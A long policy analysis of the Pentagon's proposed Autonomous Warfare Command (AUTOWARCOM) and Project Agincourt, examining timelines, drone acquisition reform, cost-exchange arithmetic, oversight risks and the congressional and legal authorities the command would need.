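In September, the goal was to establish the command by 1 October 2027. Turse found that date in Hegseth's memo, and Vincent reported it as a "target establishment date". In November, West and Strasiser wrote that the project would establish AUTOWARCOM, which would reach "Initial Operational Capability (IOC)" by the same date.

The date is the same, but establishing a headquarters is a lower standard than reaching IOC. A government can establish one by signing an order, appointing a commander and raising a flag. IOC means the headquarters can do its basic job, and it often comes much later. For example, the Pentagon re-established Space Command in August 2019, but the command didn't declare IOC until August 2021.

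Taken at face value, the November memo makes the task harder, because AUTOWARCOM would have to be working by the date the September documents set only for its creation. If it opened in October 2027 and then developed at Space Command's pace, it would reach IOC in the autumn of 2029.

Reaching IOC may also mean little, because the Pentagon decides for itself what IOC requires and has not publicly said what AUTOWARCOM must be able to do. A small staff that already manages drone contracts through DRPM UxS might qualify just by changing its name, even if Congress had granted none of the new powers. The Pentagon would find it much harder to pass off such a staff as a four-star combatant command with service-like authorities. "IOC" may also simply be a more military way of saying "open" here. The list of tasks required for IOC would settle the question by showing, for instance, whether the command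 must have bought a drone with its own money, or trained a unit and sent it to a commander who asked for it.

### The battle behind the name

Aviation Week titled an October podcast episode *'We Happy Band Of Robots'*, playing on the speech that Shakespeare's Henry V gives before the Battle of Agincourt. The episode's description reads, "Will Project Agincourt spur the new U.S. Autonomy Command to great things?" "Autonomy Command" means AUTOWARCOM. Since the project is meant to last only about a year, it can influence the command mainly through what it leaves behind, such as contracts, staff, legal powers and ways of working.

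Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, fought in 1415 during the Hundred Years' War. At Quantico, he said that an outnumbered English army defeated the French "in their legacy armor with a new technology — the longbow". By this reasoning, cheap drones could defeat expensive modern weapons.

The longbow was not new in 1415. English armies had used archers in large numbers at Falkirk in 1298, and archers had helped defeat the French at Crécy in 1346, 69 years before Agincourt. The longbow therefore had a longer record in major battles by Agincourt than drones will have when AUTOWARCOM opens in 2027.

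The richest French knights were also wearing some of the most modern armour in Europe, not "legacy" equipment, because full suits of steel plate had matured only around the start of the fifteenth century. Historians still argue about how often arrows pierced it. Good plate probably stopped many of them, but horses, visors and the thinner pieces on the limbs were more vulnerable.

Hegseth has a better point about cost. Henry paid an archer sixpence a day, half what he paid a man-at-arms, who fought in heavy armour. A bow also cost far less than a suit of armour. But drawing a war bow took great strength, which archers built up over years of practice, often from boyhood. England could therefore not replace archers as quickly as it could make bows. In 1363 Edward III ordered able-bodied men to practise archery on feast days.

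The English advantage in 1415 came from generations of training as much as from the longbow. Small drones are supposed to be attractive because both the machine and its operator are easier to replace. If so, the longbow is a poor model for them. But a drone force also needs skilled people, so the longbow may be a better model than Hegseth intended.

The ground also helped the English a great deal, and their bows might not have been enough to win on a dry, open field. The French attacked across a freshly ploughed field after heavy rain, between two woods that squeezed them together. French cavalry charged the archers first and failed, and frightened horses ran back into the men advancing on foot. Those men reached the English line tired, muddy and packed so tightly that many could hardly use their weapons. The archers then dropped their bows and joined the fighting with swords, axes and mallets.

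Nobody knows exactly how large the armies were. The historian Anne Curry, working largely from pay records, estimated roughly 9,000 English against 12,000 French, or about four to three. Other historians prefer about 6,000 English and 24,000 or more French, or at least four to one. Hegseth was right on either estimate that the English were outnumbered, but the size of the gap matters for the comparison because there is much less need to credit a wonder weapon for a win at four to three than at four to one.

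France also won the war, in 1453, which Vincent noted and Hegseth did not mention. Agincourt helped Henry conquer Normandy and, in 1420, become heir to the French throne. But in the 1440s the French king created permanent companies of paid soldiers and invested in artillery. French guns defeated an English attack at Castillon in 1453, the last major battle of the war.

This ending fits the project's name awkwardly but its stated purpose rather well, because France was the side that eventually built a system that could adapt during the Hundred Years' War. Hegseth told the same audience that the lesson of Ukraine is that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that "one type of drone wins wars."

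## How the project wants drones to be bought and improved

Hegseth calls the system he wants "warfighting acquisition", which he contrasted at Quantico with "acquisition that happens at the Pentagon". Vincent reported that it would connect the people who use weapons with entrepreneurs, have them adapt equipment in fast cycles, and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. Project Agincourt is supposed to build a prototype of this system before AUTOWARCOM opens.

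### From a unit's problem to the next version

Suppose an infantry battalion keeps losing its attack drones to jamming. Under warfighting acquisition, the battalion would describe the problem, for example "Our drones lose their radio link two kilometres out", and companies could propose a fibre-optic cable, a different radio or software that finishes the flight on its own. If the battalion instead required a particular kind of radio, it would rule out the cable and the software before anyone had tried them.

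Engineers from several companies would then work beside the battalion. The soldiers would fly the competing drones and choose one, which would receive the funding. Once the drones were in use, the engineers would learn which ones failed and why, and change the next batch. They would keep revising the drones because the enemy will change its jammers too. Hlad (2026), in *Treat operational feedback as a strategic resource, new paper argues*, reported on a similar proposal for engineers to keep developing software rather than treat it as a finished product.

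West and Strasiser described their approach in the October open letter to the armed forces and industry. They wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, and rejected paperwork milestones as a measure of success. (Less than six weeks later they sent out a page of milestones, several of them paperwork, which any new headquarters probably needs.)

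The project prefers to measure the time from a problem in the field to a working solution. This is better than counting signed documents, but somebody has to decide when to start counting, because a battalion may complain for a year before an office records its problem. Measuring speed alone would also give a good score to a drone that arrives within a month and stops working the month after, when the enemy changes frequency. If the goal is adaptation, the dates of the second and third versions and the share of each version's drones that reach their targets matter more than the date of the first version.

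A small version of the loop may already exist. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had recently set up a team to improve small armed drones and ground robots quickly, starting with first-person-view attack drones. The team began under DAWG, which has since become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare and still reports to DRPM UxS. Colonel Michael Penn, the Army officer in command, said the military adapts new technology more slowly than its enemies do. He said the work is "not just about buying 1,000 drones" and that he wants "adaptation dominance".

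Task Force Easy is also setting up a drone team to develop tactics, training and standards. The team is also meant to help the combat training centres, where units fight mock battles, evaluate new equipment. Those evaluations could matter a great deal, because an American battalion at its home base has no enemy jamming its drones and needs a convincing imitation of one before it can give engineers useful feedback.

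### The Ukrainian model

Ukraine has gone much further in letting units choose their equipment. Since August 2025, its combat units have earned points for verified missions, including reconnaissance, evacuating casualties and destroying enemy forces. They spend the points on Brave1 Market, a state website with more than 1,100 kinds of drone, ground robot and electronic-warfare equipment.

Ukraine's defence ministry says more than 400 units ordered $1 billion worth of equipment in the first year and received around 500,000 items. That works out at roughly $2,000 each. Items in stock now arrive in seven days on average.

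These figures are impressive, but seven days is the delivery time for equipment that already exists. It doesn't show how long a company needs to redesign a drone after the enemy finds a way to stop it, which is the kind of adaptation Hegseth took from Ukraine. The points system also puts units in quiet sectors at a disadvantage, because they earn few points and may need the equipment most when fighting picks up.

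American units have online marketplaces too, but a Ukrainian commander arrives with something to spend. An American commander without a budget can only look.

### What the 2025 reform already allows

Hegseth had changed much of the buying process before Project Agincourt existed. The overhaul he ordered in November 2025 let buyers do several things that warfighting acquisition needs. The Pentagon's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* tells them to use every contracting tool they have, including "quick, low-cost deals", and sets up a consortium for regular contact with industry. It also creates a Warfighting Acquisition University to train buyers, so the phrase "warfighting acquisition", which the project uses often, was already in use almost a year before Quantico.

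In its summary of the reform, The Cipher Brief listed further changes:

- Buyers can accept an "85% solution", a product that falls short of the full specification but arrives sooner, and improve it later.
- Critical components should have at least two qualified suppliers.
- Weapons should have modular designs, so that another company can replace one part without rebuilding the whole.
- A Wartime Production Unit negotiates with a contractor over all of its Pentagon business at once.
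- The department should judge buying teams by the results of the mission more than by compliance with procedure.

Other changes have reduced paperwork. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, a separate memo from senior Pentagon officials, ruled out any new layers of review. Since 1 February 2026, the department has also been able to use 31 blanket exceptions to the acquisition regulations while the formal rewrite of those regulations continues (Naval Postgraduate School newsletter, 2026).

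The Army has moved some of its buyers closer to the troops. Its acquisition chief wrote in *Transforming Army Acquisition Through The Pathway For Innovation And Technology* that it has placed acquisition offices with its component commands and its corps, which are headquarters that each command several divisions.

The table below compares these changes with what Project Agincourt's stated aims would add.

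| Step | Possible before 30 September 2026 | What the project would add |
|---|---|---|
| A unit states a problem | Yes, with fewer reviews than before | The same starting point in every service |
| Engineers work beside the unit | Yes, in parts of the Army and in DAWG | A link that covers all the services |
| Soldiers try the products | Yes, in Drone Dominance | A choice by the unit that will use them |
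| Money follows the choice | Only where a budget already exists | Money held closer to the front line |
| Results shape the next version | Yes, but GAO found weak use of feedback | One headquarters in charge of the whole cycle |

Most of the loop is therefore already legal, and the Pentagon has tried parts of it. *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) cites experts who already saw Drone Dominance as part of a wider change in how the Pentagon buys technology and develops new suppliers. The project's main addition is money near the front line, which is also the part Congress controls most.

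### One drone on two paths

Suppose the battalion reports its jamming problem in January 2027. By then, the Pentagon will have nearly finished its budget request for fiscal year 2028. If the Army has no suitable money and can't move any from elsewhere, it has to include the drone in the 2029 request. The money would then arrive on 1 October 2028 at the earliest, so no one could sign a contract until at least 21 months after the report.

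Some recent American timetables cover the steps after that. On 26 August 2026 the military equipment site Soldier Systems posted a call for ground robots. Companies had until 4 September to submit short proposals, and the trial, GroundBreaker 1 in North Dakota, was due in mid-October, about seven weeks after the call. Drone Dominance's first winners had about five months to deliver.

| Stage | Ordinary budget path | The loop, with money available |
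|---|---|---|
| Waiting for money | About 21 months | None |
| From the call to companies to the trial | About 7 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| From the trial to the last delivery | About 5 months | About 5 months |
| Total | About 28 months | About 7 months |

Both columns assume that companies already have a product close to what the battalion needs. If the product needed real development, the Army might use the middle tier of acquisition, which allows up to five years, and the drone could arrive as late as 2033. The trial and delivery times are also only planned, so the actual totals could well be longer.

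In this example, the entire 21-month difference comes from waiting for money. A faster trial saves weeks and a simpler contract might save a few months, but neither helps a battalion that has nothing to spend. Ukraine's points solve this problem. Project Agincourt could copy every other part of the loop and still be slow if each new drone had to wait for its own line in the budget.

A fund for problems that nobody has identified yet would remove the wait. But Congress would have to approve spending without knowing what the money will buy, which it has good reasons to dislike.

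GroundBreaker 1 also shows a drawback of moving fast. The organisers used a flexible type of contract that avoids much of the usual procedure, but only members of an existing consortium could take part. Companies could apply to join, though nine days is not long for a small company that has just heard of the programme.

### Calculating the cost exchange

AUTOWARCOM's mission includes "winning the cost exchange". The simplest version of this is a ratio:

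cost exchange = what the defender spends on an attack ÷ what the attacker spends on it

A defender wants a result below 1, and an attacker wants one above 1. The United States is in both positions because it buys attack drones to use against Iran and interceptors to stop Iranian drones.

Central Command put the price of LUCAS, a copy of the Shahed, at about $35,000 in December 2025. That is a reasonable estimate of the attacker's cost per drone, though nobody outside Iran knows exactly what a Shahed costs to make.

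The defender's cost depends on the interceptor. The Army paid roughly $15,000 for each Merops interceptor. The company X-Bow is developing one that would cost less than $100,000, as an alternative to missiles that cost millions (Simkins, 2026, *X-Bow out to tackle cost quandary with sub-$100,000 drone interceptor*). The table uses $2 million for such a missile, taking "millions" to mean at least two.

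| One interceptor fired at a $35,000 drone | Price | Cost exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.43 |
| X-Bow's planned interceptor | Up to $100,000 | Up to 2.9 |
| A large air-defence missile | $2 million | 57 |

With Merops, the defender spends 43 cents for each dollar the attacker spends, compared with $57 with the large missile. Merops would still cost less than the drone if the assumed drone price is wrong, at 75 cents per dollar against a $20,000 drone and 30 cents against a $50,000 one. But against a $5,000 drone, the price in Drone Dominance's first round, the defender would again spend more than the attacker, at $3 per dollar.

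All these figures assume that every shot hits. If only half do, a crew that fires one interceptor at a time will use two on average, and the ratio for Merops doubles to 0.86. Merops breaks even at a hit rate of about 43%. A crew may not have time to fire one by one at a fast drone, and three interceptors launched together cost $45,000, which raises the ratio to 1.3 even if the first one hits.

Ground equipment adds to the defender's cost. If a radar costs $10 million and helps stop 1,000 drones before it wears out or the enemy destroys it, it adds $10,000 per drone and raises the ratio for Merops from 0.43 to 0.71. The attacker must also pay for launchers and crews, but may send decoys that cost much less than $35,000 and still draw a shot.

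The ratio also leaves out what the drone would have destroyed. If a Shahed is heading for an $80 million aircraft, a $2 million missile with a 90% chance of stopping it saves $72 million on average. Firing is clearly right, even though the cost exchange is a terrible 57. The defender gets into trouble when it has to fire hundreds of times.

Stocks of interceptors matter more than their prices here. CSIS counted about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone, nearly 24 for every missile. At that rate, the Army's 13,000 Merops interceptors would last about two and a half months if each one stopped a drone, and a little over five weeks if half missed.

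Axios' *Future of Defense* described CAMP, an American programme for a cheaper missile, whose planners could seek up to 3,500 a year at full production. Against attacks on the Ukrainian scale, a year's supply would last about three weeks, so a defender with a very good ratio could still run out.

A large stock of interceptors may become outdated in the warehouse. The analyst Vitaliy Goncharuk has argued that faster and higher-flying jet drones are making today's slow interceptors obsolete, according to another newsletter from the Naval Postgraduate School. If he is right, buying 13,000 interceptors at once could be worse than buying 3,000 followed by three improved versions. This risk, which price ratios don't measure, is a good argument for warfighting acquisition.

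The claim in the Pentagon's November release about the cost exchange with Iran is hard to check, but the release's totals put an upper limit on the average price of the counter-drone systems. If the whole $782 million had gone on the 24,000 systems, they would have cost less than $33,000 each on average, slightly less than one LUCAS.

So the claim is plausible for cheap interceptors that usually hit. But a "system" could be a single-use interceptor or a jammer that works for years, and the average doesn't account for the expensive missiles that American forces were also firing. For the attack drones, the release instead makes a comparison with "multi-million-dollar exquisite munitions". That shows a saving on American weapons, but working out the cost exchange would also require knowing what Iran spent to stop the drones.

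### Waste, oversight and equipment that doesn't fit together

Former defence officials and contracting experts told Turse that both AUTOWARCOM and Project Meridian could lead to runaway spending, waste, fraud and abuse. Turse also reported that the design of the command's purchasing powers would prevent effective oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). This blog post retells Turse's article, so it adds no independent evidence.

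These are predictions about a command that doesn't exist, and some were made anonymously, but they have a reasonable basis. Many small purchases by many units are harder to audit than one large contract, and Congress already has difficulty following combatant commands' spending. The sums could also be very large. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Hegseth said in October the Pentagon needs $50 billion from a reconciliation bill to expand its autonomous systems. A 1% loss would be $500 million.

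The Pentagon's reply is mostly about the harm done by delay. West said in the November release that DRPM UxS exists "to cut through red tape", and the open letter's line about imprecision suggests that West and Strasiser know the risk. They are right to object to red tape, since the ordinary process has wasted enormous amounts while following its own rules. But a promise to be precise doesn't replace controls, and an auditor would want to know who may spend how much, who checks the invoices and when a failing product loses its funding.

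The loop could also create a conflict of interest at its first step. An engineer who spends weeks with a battalion will help it understand its problem, and may steer it towards a problem that the engineer's company solves. Federal contracting rules normally restrict a company from writing a specification and then competing for the work. Bringing in several companies, as the reform's preference for two suppliers encourages, would reduce the danger, but not by much if the others arrived after the first company had defined the problem.

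If every battalion chooses its own drone, the army could end up with dozens of types that can't share a controller or a picture of the battlefield. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, an Army official named Gibbs says something similar has already happened under the ordinary process. Requirements described specific platforms but not the rules for connecting them, so units received drones that each needed their own operator and didn't work as a network.

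The Pentagon has already tried the obvious remedy with radios, by giving one office the job of agreeing a common design. The Joint Tactical Radio System was supposed to let all the services talk to each other. In an essay for Soldier Systems, the defence strategist Sara Muiños wrote that the Pentagon cancelled it after spending more than 15 years and roughly $6 billion on it. Each service added requirements that made sense for its own needs, and the vehicle version ended up weighing more than 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms).

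Muiños argued that nobody had the job of reconciling what engineers could build with what operators needed, and that later reforms made buying faster without creating such a job. Warfighting acquisition might create one, since it puts engineers and operators in the same place. But it does this one unit at a time, and the radio failed because the services disagreed. A four-star commander could settle such disagreements more easily than a battalion could.

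The Army is trying a compromise in which companies keep their own products but must make them connect. More than 50 companies and 600 people took part in the first round of its Operation Jailbreak, which aimed to open up more than 74 systems that had worked in isolation. The Army has since opened a permanent site in Alabama, where a company must show that its product connects to a government-owned system before a full review and testing. This seems more promising than choosing one drone for everybody, though it adds a step to a process that is supposed to be short.

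Even a good buying process would remove only some of the obstacles. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, used autonomous drones as a case study and found eight: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing, integration and oversight. Warfighting acquisition directly addresses the bureaucratic processes and may help with integration and culture. It can't make American factories produce more motors, and it makes oversight harder unless somebody plans for it at the same time.

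### Project Meridian and the conflict-of-interest charges

AUTOWARCOM and Project Meridian are separate efforts with different problems, though Turse's article and some of the accounts that repeat it criticise them together. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is leading the commissioning of Meridian, which is meant to identify the areas of future warfare that the United States must dominate and the technologies it will need to master quickly.

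The conflict-of-interest charge is strongest against Meridian. Musk runs SpaceX, which launches military satellites, and Luckey's Anduril makes drones and other weapons. Both companies could profit if the Pentagon follows their founders' advice about what to buy next. Gingrich, a former House Speaker, doesn't run a weapons company, so the charge is weaker in his case.

Hegseth defended Meridian as a way to achieve "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come". That is a reason to have a study, but not a reason for two of its three directors to be people who sell to the Pentagon. The best argument for choosing them is probably that they know what industry can build, but the Pentagon could learn that by calling them as witnesses.

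The complaint about purchasing powers that weaken oversight applies only to AUTOWARCOM, because Meridian is a four-month study and doesn't buy weapons. The warnings about waste apply to both, but they matter far more for AUTOWARCOM, which may one day handle tens of billions of dollars.

The two could still affect each other. Meridian's directors are due to finish three weeks after the Pentagon's deadline for choosing AUTOWARCOM's commander. If they recommend a type of drone that Anduril makes and the command then buys it, the study's conflict of interest will extend to a contract. A competition in which soldiers test rival products would protect against this reasonably well, provided that no one who wrote the study helped decide what the competition tests.

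## What Congress must grant and what the Pentagon can do alone

Project Agincourt can't put money closer to the front line unless Congress provides it. Much of the rest depends less on Congress, because existing law lets the President create new headquarters and lets the Defense Secretary delegate many powers. AUTOWARCOM could therefore open on time without new legislation, but it would be a much weaker command than the one Hegseth described.

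The full version takes four separate legal acts, and completing one does not complete the others.

| Act | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the combatant command | The President | Not done |
| Appointing a four-star commander | The President nominates, the Senate votes | Pentagon's choice due in January |
| Granting service-like authorities | Congress, apart from powers the Defense Secretary can delegate | Talks with Congress due by the end of the month |
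| Appropriating money | Congress | Senate bill still a draft in mid-November |

### The President's power to create commands

The President can create a combatant command without further permission from Congress. Vincent wrote that a new command "requires statutory authorization", but Section 161 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, already provides it. The section directs the President to establish combatant commands through the Defense Secretary, with advice from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The President must notify Congress within 60 days of creating one, except during hostilities, so the war with Iran might remove that duty.

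George W. Bush used this power to create Africa Command. In 2018, Congress called for a space command inside Strategic Command, and a few months later Trump ordered a full combatant command for space instead.

The Senate's defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 also offers some indirect evidence. Its contents list, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has six sections on combatant commands for Africa, Europe, the Indo-Pacific and other regions. All six already exist, so they evidently didn't need sections of their own to be set up. The senators may want to make the commands harder to abolish. In December 2025 the Pentagon floated a plan to cut their number from eleven to eight, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*.

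Section 161 gives the President, not Hegseth, the power to establish a combatant command. Without Trump's signature, Hegseth could at most approve a sub-unified command inside an existing combatant command, which was the plan in April.

Vincent's statement is much more accurate when applied to the new command's powers. Under section 164, a combatant commander controls the operations, joint training and logistics of assigned forces. Section 166 gives each command its own budget proposal, but the activities it lists are joint exercises, force training, contingencies and selected operations, not developing new drones. If Trump signed an order under current law, AUTOWARCOM would start with roughly the powers of Central Command.

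Confirming a commander would not change that, because the Senate's vote decides who gets the job and the fourth star without adding to the post's powers. Confirmation can also take months. In 2023 one senator, Tommy Tuberville, held up hundreds of military promotions for about ten months in a dispute over abortion policy, and for part of that time the Army, Navy and Marine Corps all had acting chiefs. An acting commander could similarly open AUTOWARCOM, probably with fewer than four stars.

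### Special Operations Command

Special Operations Command, which leads units such as the Army's Green Berets and the Navy SEALs, comes closest to being a combatant command with service-like authorities. Roger Wicker, a Republican senator, cites it as the model for a robotics command and predicted "similar success stories" in *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare* (2026).

After the failed hostage rescue in Iran, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and William Cohen, a Republican, wrote the law that created U.S. Special Operations Command. Congress passed it in 1986 over the Pentagon's objections, and most of it is now in section 167 of Title 10. The command's main job is to prepare special operations forces, while regional commanders normally direct their missions.

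Three of the command's powers matter for the comparison with AUTOWARCOM:

- It has its own category in the Pentagon's long-term budget, Major Force Program 11, so its money doesn't have to compete inside the Army's or Navy's budget.
- Its commander can develop and buy equipment that is "peculiar" to special operations.
- Its staff includes an acquisition executive, who supervises purchases and negotiates with the services over programmes they run for the command.

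The word "peculiar" limits what Special Operations Command pays for. The Air Force can buy a standard transport aircraft, for instance, and Special Operations Command then pays for the changes that let the plane refuel helicopters at low altitude at night. This boundary is workable because hardly anybody else needs those changes.

That line would be much harder to draw for drones. Infantry battalions, destroyers and fighter squadrons all have uses for them, so a power to buy whatever is peculiar to uncrewed systems would cover equipment in almost every part of the services. A narrower power, covering only equipment for AUTOWARCOM's own units, would be easier to grant but would exclude most of the military's drones.

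After the 1986 law passed, the Pentagon was slow to give up control of the money, and Congress legislated again in 1987 and 1988. Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft handed most of the budget to the command in January 1989, 26 months after the law that created it. AUTOWARCOM would control its own budget in about February 2029 if Congress granted it the same powers in December 2026 and the handover took as long.

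The handover may be quicker this time because Hegseth is asking for the new command, whereas in the 1980s Congress forced one on a reluctant Pentagon. The military services, which would lose some control, may still be as reluctant as they were then.

### Cyber Command's slower route

Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks enemy ones, gained its powers in stages. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered its creation in 2009 as a sub-unified command under Strategic Command. In 2015 Congress let its commander buy up to $75 million of equipment a year for a limited period. A 2016 law, now section 167b of Title 10, directed the President to make it a full combatant command, and it became one in 2018. Cyber Command gained control over the budget for the cyber forces in 2024, under a law passed in 2021.

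It took 15 years to get from the first order to control of the budget. The process shows how Congress tends to behave when it isn't sure about a new command. Congress started with a small sum and an expiry date, and granted more after seeing how the command used it. The 15 years would be an unfair forecast, because nobody planned for it to take that long and much of the time went on building a force from almost nothing.

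| | Special Operations Command | Cyber Command | AUTOWARCOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding step | 1986 law | 2009 order, then a 2016 law | Hegseth's 2026 announcement |
| Control of a budget | Since 1989 | Since 2024 | Wanted |
| Power to buy equipment | Equipment peculiar to special operations | Capped at first, now equipment peculiar to cyber operations | Wanted, scope not public |
| People | Services recruit and promote them | Services recruit and promote them | Hegseth wants "service-like" powers |

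Even Special Operations Command doesn't recruit its own people straight from civilian life or run its own promotion system. It trains them and monitors their careers, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps still employ them. If Hegseth means "service-like" literally, AUTOWARCOM would need more authority over personnel than either of the commands it resembles.

Special Operations Command has recently received roughly $14 billion a year, and the fiscal 2027 request for DAWG alone was about four times that. Congress may well want tighter conditions on the larger amount.

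### The Senate's own plan for a robotics command

Senators proposed a four-star command for drones more than three months before Hegseth did. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, or RASCOM, into section 917 of its authorization bill. According to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026), the command would have a role in testing and limited acquisition powers. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9.

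RASCOM would train forces, write doctrine and make sure different systems work together. It would use drones in operations "through other combatant commands", according to the committee text quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Wicker wrote that RASCOM would mainly support the regional commands and would not be a standalone fighting force. By contrast, AUTOWARCOM's approved mission leaves open whether that command would send drone units into combat itself.

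The proposal appears to let the Pentagon create the command without requiring it to. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary refers to "permitting" the command, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reported that the committee did not want to force the Pentagon to act. The Arms Control Association's description of the proposal as a mandate therefore looks mistaken.

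Section 161 already lets the President create a combatant command, so the President doesn't need the permission in section 917. Section 917 would be useful mainly for the powers it would add to those of an ordinary combatant command, especially the limited authority to buy equipment. It would also give the Pentagon some political cover.

The permissive wording helped win support from at least one Democrat. Tim Kaine of Virginia opposed the bill as a whole but backed this amendment, which was "permissive, not mandatory", as Novelly reported. Votes on the bill are therefore not a reliable guide to lawmakers' views on drones.

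Wicker's case for RASCOM rests partly on a rescue in June 2026, when an uncrewed Navy boat picked up two Army helicopter crewmen from the Strait of Hormuz. The boat belonged to Task Force 59, and Wicker argues that a permanent command would stop the military from treating work in such units as a temporary assignment. This is a sensible argument for better careers and common standards, but it doesn't show that the command needs to buy its own boats, since Task Force 59 evidently already had one. Wicker's article also mentions that the boat's maker, Saronic, is expanding in Mississippi, the state he represents. This gives him a local reason to support the proposal, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

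The Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force and Space Force, wrote to the committee's leaders, Wicker and Jack Reed, to oppose section 917. Its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* warned that the new command would "greatly complicate" how the services develop, buy and use uncrewed systems.

Responsible Statecraft, a magazine of the Quincy Institute, which generally favours a smaller military role abroad, published further objections. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute pointed out that another four-star headquarters is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's promise to cut the number of generals. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute argued that central control is a poor fit for many robotic systems because they will become part of a soldier's personal equipment.

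Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center warned that a new command would quickly acquire people with a stake in keeping it. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer, added that a command's functions and staff tend to survive elsewhere even if its headquarters closes. If they are right, Congress has more influence now than it will have in five years, and it could consider granting authority that expires unless renewed, like Cyber Command's first purchasing authority.

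### Where the authorization bill stands

RASCOM's future depends on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. On 14 July 2026 a motion to begin debate on the Senate version, which needed 60 votes, failed by 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026).

Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that most Democrats in both chambers objected to the war with Iran. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said supporting anything in defence amounted to supporting "this war with no end in sight". That objection would also apply to a bill without a robotics command. House Republicans had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification measure that had already stalled in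 the Senate.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. The summary of a mid-November draft of a separate spending bill still referred to the authorization act by its Senate bill number. Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than six decades, often in December, so a late agreement would be normal. The negotiators have until this Congress ends on 3 January to keep section 917, rewrite it for AUTOWARCOM or drop it.

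In October Cancian found support from both parties for some of Hegseth's latest initiatives and opposition to others. AUTOWARCOM seems to attract both support and opposition. Wicker and Kaine both accept the idea of a robotics command, but only under a clause that permits one without requiring it and limits its buying powers. Handing over budgets, purchases and people would go much further.

The same Senate bill shows how Congress can support a programme while keeping some control over it. Section 837, which deals with the small-drone industry, would stop DAWG from committing more than 80% of its fiscal 2027 money until the Pentagon delivers two reports that earlier laws require and that appear overdue. If DAWG received its full request of $54.6 billion, the condition would hold back about $10.9 billion.

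### Authorising and providing the money

Congress provides money through appropriations bills or, occasionally, reconciliation, so an authorization act alone would not fund AUTOWARCOM. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that the command's start-up money is to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage is in doubt.

Reconciliation is also poorly suited to granting the powers Hegseth wants. The Senate's rules let members strike provisions that have no real effect on the budget, so the bill could pay for drones but probably couldn't change who is allowed to manage them. Hegseth may therefore need Congress to pass two separate bills.

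Congress could also provide some of the money through the ordinary spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) dated its draft 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. The draft would turn nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time mandatory money into regular annual funding, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The committee lists drones and counter-drone technology among its priorities and argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not bring progress.

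This is better for AUTOWARCOM than it may sound, because a command that has to replace its drones every year needs predictable money more than one enormous payment. But the bill was still a draft, and Congress could fund every drone Hegseth wants while giving all of the money to the services, leaving none for AUTOWARCOM's commander to direct.

### What Hegseth could delegate

If Congress passes no law, West and Strasiser propose that Hegseth delegate "available authorities". Section 113 of Title 10 lets a defence secretary exercise most of the office's powers through other people and organisations in the department, but Hegseth can delegate only powers that the law gives to the secretary.

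| Aim | Without a new law | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A headquarters and staff | Yes, once Trump creates the command | It needs existing posts and money |
| Drone units | Yes, Hegseth can direct the services to assign forces | The services remain responsible for recruiting and equipping them |
| Training and doctrine | Largely, by making AUTOWARCOM the lead | Service schools and budgets stay where they are |
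| Signing contracts | Probably, within existing rules | Only with money that Congress has provided for that purpose |
| An independent budget | No, beyond what section 166 allows | The services' money stays in their accounts |
| A four-star commander | No | The Senate must confirm |
| Permanent powers | No | The next secretary can withdraw a delegation |

A combatant command can sign contracts without a section of its own in Title 10. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, does so, and the Pentagon's acquisition rules have long listed it among the organisations that may. However, it mostly buys transport services, which is a smaller step than designing a new weapon and paying for its production.

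Congress has treated that bigger step as something it should control. Besides the laws for Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, it once passed a temporary provision, section 167a, that let the defence secretary delegate the power to develop and buy certain equipment to the command then in charge of joint experiments. The provision excluded any system expected to cost $10 million or more to develop, or $50 million or more to procure. Drone Dominance's first order, at $150 million, would have been three times the procurement limit. Lawyers and congressional committees would certainly ask why Congress had passed these laws if a secretary could delegate such a power alone, though the laws don't prove that a secretary could never do so.

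Putting the new command inside Special Operations Command would not avoid the problem. It could use that command's buying powers, but only for equipment peculiar to special operations, which would not include a quadcopter for every infantry platoon.

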